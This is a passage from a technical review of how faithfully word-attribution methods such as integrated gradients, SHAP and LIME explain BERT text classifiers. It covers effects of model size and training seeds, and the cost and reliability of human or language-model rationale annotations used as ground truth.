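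| Weights | Classifier accuracy | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients, 50 steps | Kernel SHAP, 500 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 million | 93.9% | 12% | 28% | 40% |
| 42 million | 91.7% | 16% | 39% | 41% |
| 29 million | 90.8% | 21% | 38% | 39% |
| 11 million | 86.5% | 20% | 41% | 42% |

Integrated gradients does much better on the three smaller models, although they are worse classifiers. Kernel SHAP's results barely change with model size. If the smaller models relied more on the strongly rated words, Kernel SHAP should have improved too. It seems more likely that integrated gradients has more trouble with the largest model. The comparison is imperfect because Bartička tested each model only on sentences that model labelled correctly and with some confidence, and because only the largest model distinguishes capital letters.

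The length of training has a similar effect. Bartička trained the largest BERT for one to five rounds, and it began to overfit, fitting the training sentences more closely while its error on new ones rose. Between one round and five, the result for integrated gradients fell from 34% to 22%, and for gradient × input from 13.5% to 9.7%. Kernel SHAP stayed at about 41%. He suggests that the overfitted model behaves erratically on the artificial points that integrated gradients evaluates between the baseline and the text.

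These results are a reason for caution about Dhayalkar's experiment with planted markers. The marker's share of gradient × input fell after the third round of training, but the method may have become less accurate while the classifier relied on the marker as much as before. Running a method that doesn't use gradients on the same saved models would help show whether the classifier's reliance on the marker changed.

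Larger models can have more faithful explanations. A study by Heyen and colleagues, cited by Kamp and colleagues, ran LIME on four versions of DeBERTaV3, a relative of BERT, with 22 to 304 million weights. Faithfulness improved with size on most measures, but agreement with human marks did not.

### Equal accuracy, different explanations

Two training runs with the same data and settings but different random seeds can produce equally accurate classifiers whose explanations differ. The seed controls the order of the training texts, the starting weights of the classification head, and which units the training program switches off at each step. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) compared text classifiers that differed only in their starting weights and found that the same attribution method ranked the words differently even when the predictions matched.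 *More Than Words* (2021) used SHAP to score whole sentences of film reviews for two such BERT classifiers. The top-scoring quarter of sentences was identical for both classifiers in 53% of reviews.

Matching predictions don't guarantee matching attributions, because a label depends only on which side of a threshold the output falls, while a gradient depends on the slope. Suppose a classifier has one input, *x*, and labels it positive when the output is above zero. The outputs *x* and *x*³ always give the same label, but at *x* = 2 their slopes are 1 and 12. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) proves that for any classifier with two labels, one can construct another that assigns the same label to every input but has arbitrarily different gradients almost everywhere.

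How much real classifiers differ depends on the task. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained 200 models per task and kept a subset whose accuracies did not differ significantly. They used only texts that all these models labelled the same way. For each text, they correlated each model's LRP scores with the average scores of the others.

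Their simplest task was to tell ten-word sentences containing "John" from otherwise identical sentences containing "James". All 100 models they compared classified every sentence correctly, and the correlations were close to 1, with nearly all the relevance on the name. When they shuffled the words of each sentence, stability fell slightly. When they replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class, correlations for that class dropped to around 0.7. The models still assigned the same labels, but sentences in that class had no deciding word, and each model spread its scores somewhat differently.

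Loncour and colleagues found a similar contrast in real texts. Explanations were more stable for abstracts in astrophysics and mathematics, which have distinctive vocabularies, than for French-language press articles classified as news or opinion. The articles were also more than twice as long, and the classifiers were less accurate on them (96% compared with 99.8%), so vocabulary may not be the only reason.

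Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) studied the same press articles in an earlier paper, *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*. They argue that developers should look at the distribution of explanations over many equally good models instead of relying on one model's explanation. They also trained a simpler model on hand-designed text features. It gave the same explanation after every training run, but was slightly less accurate.

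An unstable explanation can still be correct. If a review contains five words of praise, one classifier may rely on two of them and an otherwise similar classifier on the other three, so a faithful method should score the words differently for each classifier. Stability doesn't show that a method is correct either, since a method that always highlighted the first word would be perfectly stable.

Averages over many texts vary much less than single explanations. Across five training runs of the largest BERT in the Czech thesis, the result for integrated gradients had a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points, which is small compared with the ten-point gap between this model and the next smaller one. Five runs are therefore probably enough to detect large differences between classifiers, but not to judge how far to trust the highlights on a single review.

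### Pre-training data

The clearest evidence that pre-training data affect explanations still comes from the brain-scan study by Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues. Networks learn about edges and textures from photographs and scans, whereas BERT learns which words go together, so the effect on a text classifier could be larger, smaller or in the opposite direction.

The nearest comparison for text is the other half of the Czech thesis, which used Czech news articles. The ground truth consists of keywords that journalists had assigned to articles and that are at least four times as common in a category as expected by chance. Three classifiers started from different pre-trained models: a Czech BERT, a smaller Czech model, and a compact multilingual model. With integrated gradients, the five highest-scoring tokens covered 25.6% of the keyword positions for the Czech BERT and 29.5% for the multilingual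 model, which might suggest that broader pre-training helps.

However, random scores covered 5.7% for the Czech BERT and 10.4% for the multilingual model. On a scale where chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, both models score 0.21, and the smaller Czech model scores slightly higher, at 0.25. The three models also differ in size, design and accuracy (the multilingual one has an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.85 for the Czech BERT), so even a clear difference in these scores could not have been attributed to the language of the pre-training text.

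## Why ground truth is scarce

The Czech news experiment could use keywords as ground truth because journalists had already assigned them for another purpose. Most text collections have no such keywords, so experimenters must either construct the ground truth themselves or pay people to mark words, and more money solves only some of the problems.

### What marking costs

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, timed four people labelling film reviews, with and without marking the reasons for each label. Marking reasons made the work take 1.6, 1.9, 2.4 and 4.5 times as long. Zaidan and colleagues think the extra time is modest for most annotators because anyone who chooses a label has to find reasons for it anyway. But their guidelines told annotators not to go out of their way to mark everything and let them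 skim plot summaries, so the marks are incomplete even when the work takes twice as long.

*Explaining Why*, a later study with 332 participants by Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues, found that marking words took about 2.5 times as long as labelling alone. It took 3.8 times as long when participants also marked words that pointed to the opposite label.

The price of exhaustive annotation depends heavily on the texts. The table shows what DeYoung and colleagues paid each annotator. The figure for film reviews is calculated from an hourly rate of $8.50.

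| Texts | Annotators | Time per text | Pay per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | fluent English speakers | 5 minutes | $0.71 |
| Wikipedia articles with a yes/no question | online crowdworkers | 21 minutes | $1.50 |
| Clinical trial articles | medical professionals | 31 minutes | $13 |

The crowdworkers earned only about $4.30 an hour, which DeYoung and colleagues say they didn't intend, so paying them fairly would cost more. The trial articles cost 18 times as much to mark as the film reviews but are only about six times as long, so they cost roughly three times as much per word.

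Checking the marks adds to the cost. For each task in their English and Chinese datasets, Wang and colleagues had two language students mark the words and three experienced annotators score the result. The team returned low-scoring work to the students and discarded any text that still failed after three rounds. Each task took about a month and a half and cost 15.5 yuan (a little over two US dollars) per text.

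By comparison, computing can be cheap. All of Wilming and colleagues' training runs for GECOBench add up to less than nine hours.

The cost of marking rationales limits datasets of long texts most. ERASER has 2,000 film reviews, while Sullivan and colleagues took their reviews from a collection of 50,000 that have labels but no marked rationales. By contrast, e-SNLI has rationales for about 549,000 training pairs because its sentences are short and a typical mark is only one or two words long.

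### Agreement on labels and on words

Sullivan and colleagues gave every participant the same ten film reviews. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was close to 1 for the participants' labels but only about 0.3 for the words they marked, even among people with the same instructions and software. In one group, a quarter of the participants marked less than 8.8% of the words and another quarter marked more than 18.2%.

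The annotation software affected which words participants marked more than the wording of the instructions did. Participants who could drag the mouse across several words tended to mark whole phrases, such as "worst movie I have seen". Those who had to click each word tended to mark "worst movie", or just "worst" if the instructions also told them to select "words" instead of "words and phrases". If an attribution method divides its score equally between "worst" and "movie", its mass accuracy is 0.5 against "worst" alone and 1 against the other two sets of marks, even though the classifier and the method are the same.

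Annotators sometimes disagree only because one is more thorough than another. Of Zaidan and colleagues' four annotators, the least thorough marked 5 phrases per review and the most thorough marked 11. About 80% of the least thorough annotator's phrases overlapped with the most thorough annotator's, but only 40% of the most thorough annotator's phrases overlapped with the least thorough annotator's. Annotators also disagree about which label a passage supports. One marked "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as a reason to call a review positive, and another marked part of the same passage as a reason to call it negative.

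Agreement looks better for ERASER, where DeYoung and colleagues report Cohen's kappa values from 0.62 for the yes/no questions to 0.85 for FEVER. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. But the FEVER figure comes from just 24 documents, and its annotators marked whole sentences, which leaves less room for disagreement than marking single words.

The kappa of 0.71 for film reviews measures each of two annotators' agreement with a "majority" that includes that annotator's own vote. Recall against this majority is 0.99 and precision is 0.69. The majority probably consists of the words both annotators marked. If so, each annotator would have marked nearly all of them, and only about 69% of the words one annotator marked would also have been marked by the other. Comparing the two annotators directly would give a lower kappa.

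Experimenters usually merge different annotators' marks into one answer, and the merging rule can have odd effects. For datasets with marked words, *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* keeps a word if at least half of the people who marked words in the text chose it. In HateXplain, a word therefore needs two votes if three people marked the post but only one if two did, so the standard is looser for posts that fewer people marked.

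Muscato and colleagues object that merging annotations hides disagreements that may be reasonable, especially about hate speech. Weighting each word by the share of annotators who marked it would keep the disagreement in the data, but the weights would still reflect only the annotators' judgments.

### When one reason is enough

In Wang and colleagues' sentiment data, annotators found that English texts had an average of 2.1 separate sets of words that each justified the label, and Chinese texts had 1.4. The average was 1.0 for question pairs and reading comprehension, so this redundancy is mainly a problem for tasks like sentiment analysis.

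A classifier might use all three adjectives in the review "The plot is dull, the acting is wooden and the jokes are stale." A correct attribution might then give 0.28 to "dull", 0.35 to "wooden", 0.27 to "stale" and 0.01 to each of the other ten words. An annotator who stops at the first good reason would mark only "dull".

| Marked words | Mass accuracy | Precision at *k* | Mass accuracy of random scores |
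|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.28 | 0 | 0.08 |
| dull, wooden, stale | 0.90 | 1 | 0.23 |

The correct attribution ranks "wooden" first, so its precision against the incomplete marks is zero. A wrong attribution that assigned 0.90 to "dull" would score much higher.

Wang and colleagues compare an attribution only with the set it matches best. This is fair to a classifier that uses only "wooden", but not to one that uses all three adjectives. If the experimenter selects the top three words, the best match is a one-word set, so precision is 1/3, recall is 1, and token F1 is only 0.50.

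Marking every reason and measuring mass accuracy would be fair to both classifiers, because mass accuracy doesn't penalise a method for leaving out marked words. But when annotators had to mark everything in DeYoung and colleagues' validation reviews, the number of marked phrases per review rose from about 8 to 12, and the average phrase grew from 6.6 to 12.8 tokens. The longer phrases probably contain more words that no classifier needs, and they make it easier to score well by chance.

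Annotators can also miss useful evidence even when they try to mark all of it. When Wang and colleagues removed every marked word from their English sentiment texts, a RoBERTa classifier still labelled 70.6% of the texts correctly. The remaining words evidently contain some information about the label.

### What no annotator can supply

An attribution method is supposed to show which words a trained classifier used. Human annotations can't show this, even if a thousand annotators mark every reason and agree perfectly, because the annotations record how people read the texts.

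Researchers often work around the lack of ground truth by relying on the classifier's accuracy. According to DFKI, the central assumption of such comparisons is that a classifier that predicts accurately does so for the intended reasons.

This assumption holds only if the classifier can't get the label right any other way. When a review contains redundant evidence, such as a complaint and a rating, the marks are incomplete and there is less reason to believe that the classifier relied on them.

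Even if an experimenter knew which words one classifier relies on, they would have to identify those words again after each new training run, whereas human rationales can be reused for any number of classifiers.

Wrong predictions also complicate comparisons between classifiers. Rychener and colleagues point out that the reasons for the correct label can't serve as ground truth for a wrong one. If experimenters keep the misclassified texts, a more accurate classifier will seem to have better explanations. If they drop those texts, they test each classifier on a different set. Rychener and colleagues therefore supply trained classifiers with their data, so that everyone explains the same models. This makes attribution methods easier to compare, but a developer with a different classifier still has no ground truth for it.

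### More certainty, less natural text

Experimenters can be more certain of the ground truth if they change the texts or labels until a correct prediction has few possible explanations. The table lists the main designs, from the most natural to the most artificial.

| Ground truth | What the experimenter changes | Evidence that the classifier uses the marked words |
|---|---|---|
| Human rationales | nothing | accuracy alone |
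| Answer sentence | the task, which becomes a yes/no question | deleting the sentence usually changes the prediction |
| Gender words in GECO | words in every sentence, and the task | accuracy on sentences that are otherwise nearly identical |
| Planted nonsense tokens | a sixth of the training texts, and their labels | near-perfect accuracy where an ordinary classifier is at chance |
| Planted words with random labels | all the texts and labels | accuracy above the limit for the original text |

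GECO provides stronger evidence than human rationales but weaker evidence than planted tokens. A classifier that ignored every altered word, including the verb, would give all three versions of a sentence the same label and be right one third of the time. High accuracy therefore shows that a classifier uses some of the altered words, but not which ones or how much the unaltered words also affect its output.

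Wilming and colleagues give up realism for this control. They describe predicting a sentence's gender as more of an academic problem, with no immediate application, and say that extrapolating directly from it to more complex tasks is hard.

Researchers rarely know the ground truth with certainty for the classifiers that people deploy. They can use a program to plant tokens in a million texts and record every position, but they must then assume that an attribution method will work as well on natural cues. If they use human rationales instead, they must assume that the classifier uses the marked words.

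### Why words are harder to control than pixels

The trade-off is less severe for images. DFKI's catalogue of designs includes images built from simple shapes, with a fixed rule that determines the label from the shapes. An experimenter can move a shape or make one pixel slightly brighter and still have a valid image. But in text, there is no word one per cent of the way from "dull" to "lively", and replacing one word often means changing others to keep the sentence grammatical.

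GECO's unmarked verb clue and a change in sentence length both result from this. Replacing "Aunt" with "Parent's Sibling" in the all-words dataset lengthens a seven-word sentence to eight words and raises the share of marked words from 3/7 to 4/8, so even random scores do better on the non-binary version. The phrase is also unusual enough to be a clue by itself.

Changing a word can also alter the meaning of its neighbours. Sullivan and colleagues asked some groups of participants to mark reasons for both labels. In two of these groups, more than 70% of participants marked the same word for both labels at least once, for instance "not very interesting" as a negative reason and "interesting" as a positive one. Deleting "not" from such a phrase also reverses the effect of "interesting".

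Even edits meant to preserve meaning need human care. For each task, Wang and colleagues had two people write the edits and two others check them. One edit successfully turns a question about reasons to travel alone into "List some reasons to travel alone". Another produces "the hotel is commented by the customer", which is hardly standard English, so a classifier might react to the odd wording.

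A language model can write more fluent replacements, as in Mihaila and colleagues' variant of LIME. With GPT-4.1, this took 53 minutes for 150 texts, or about 21 seconds each. But a fluent replacement has its own meaning. If the language model replaces "dull" with "slow", the classifier's output reflects both the removal of "dull" and the addition of "slow".

### Language models as annotators

Language models could also mark the words at much lower cost, but Wilming and colleagues found GPT-4 too inconsistent to label GECO. Newer models might follow GECO's explicit rules better, though evidence from related tasks is a reason for caution.

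In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, mark factual errors in generated text, translation errors and propaganda techniques. The models agreed only moderately with human annotators, but they made errors about as often as skilled crowdworkers and cost a fraction as much.

In a preliminary test on factual errors, Llama 3.3 had an F1 of 0.20 with the full guidelines and 0.11 without them. Asking it to reason step by step lowered its F1 to 0.09, because it generated arguments against marking many of the errors. Kasner and colleagues used models from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are much stronger.

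*Universal NER v2* (2026) had three language models mark names in 19 datasets in various languages. The best model's average F1 was 0.497, against 0.741 between human annotators. On Hebrew and Korean, the models marked 30–60% fewer names than people did. The models got the human annotators' guidelines, with no attempt to improve the prompts, so better results are probably possible. But it is usually easier to tell whether a word belongs to a name than whether it justifies a label, so rationales may be even harder to mark.

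Some researchers already use machine-made rationales as ground truth. For film-review sentences and a grammar task, *Learning to Explain* (2026) had a language model propose which words to mark and two people verify a subset. Agreement between the two people (alpha) was 0.84 on 195 film-review sentences and 0.64 on 51 grammar examples. Sullivan and colleagues found only 0.3 on full reviews. Short sentences with words like "excellent" are easier to mark, but the two people also started from the same proposed marks. If both accept a reasonable suggestion, they appear to agree even if they would have marked different words on their own.

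Mihaila and colleagues report the same verification figures for the ground truth in their comparison, so a language model had produced the marks on two of the three datasets. Their new variant of LIME, which won the comparison, also uses a language model, and similarities between the models' outputs could have given it an advantage. But it also won on HateXplain, where people made the marks, which suggests that this isn't the whole explanation.

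The marks for the grammar task average 15 tokens, compared with 9 for the longer posts in HateXplain, so the grammar marks probably cover most of each sentence. That would leave few unmarked words for comparison, so the scores on that task are likely to be noisy.

A language model has no more access than a human annotator to what a BERT classifier used to make a prediction, although better language models would make rationales cheaper and perhaps more consistent.

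### Languages and specialist fields

Wang and colleagues list twelve earlier datasets with marked words, phrases or sentences, all in English. One covers clinical trials and another scientific claims, but none covers law.

Their own Chinese data show that evaluation in a new language requires a suitable classifier as well as marks. A Chinese RoBERTa was right on 95.1% of the test texts from the collection it was trained on, but on only 59.8% of the new sentiment texts, most of which came from the logs of a public online service. For about four in ten of the new texts, the marks support a label that the classifier didn't predict. Data of this kind are gradually becoming available in other languages. *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026), for instance, uses human rationales for hate speech in Portuguese.

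Planted nonsense tokens should work in any language, but GECO's method is harder to transfer. It would need many more changes in Spanish, where adjectives often agree with the subject's gender, and its basic pronoun swap would be impossible in Finnish, which uses the same word for "he" and "she".

In specialist fields, annotators are expensive. DeYoung and colleagues paid four medical professionals to mark 125 articles for ERASER. They assigned only one person to each article because they expected experts to agree, so the most expensive marks in ERASER are the only ones with no agreement figure. At the same speed and price, having three people mark each of 1,000 articles would take 1,550 hours and cost $39,000. Legal documents would probably cost at least as much to mark, since they are often long and need annotators with legal training.
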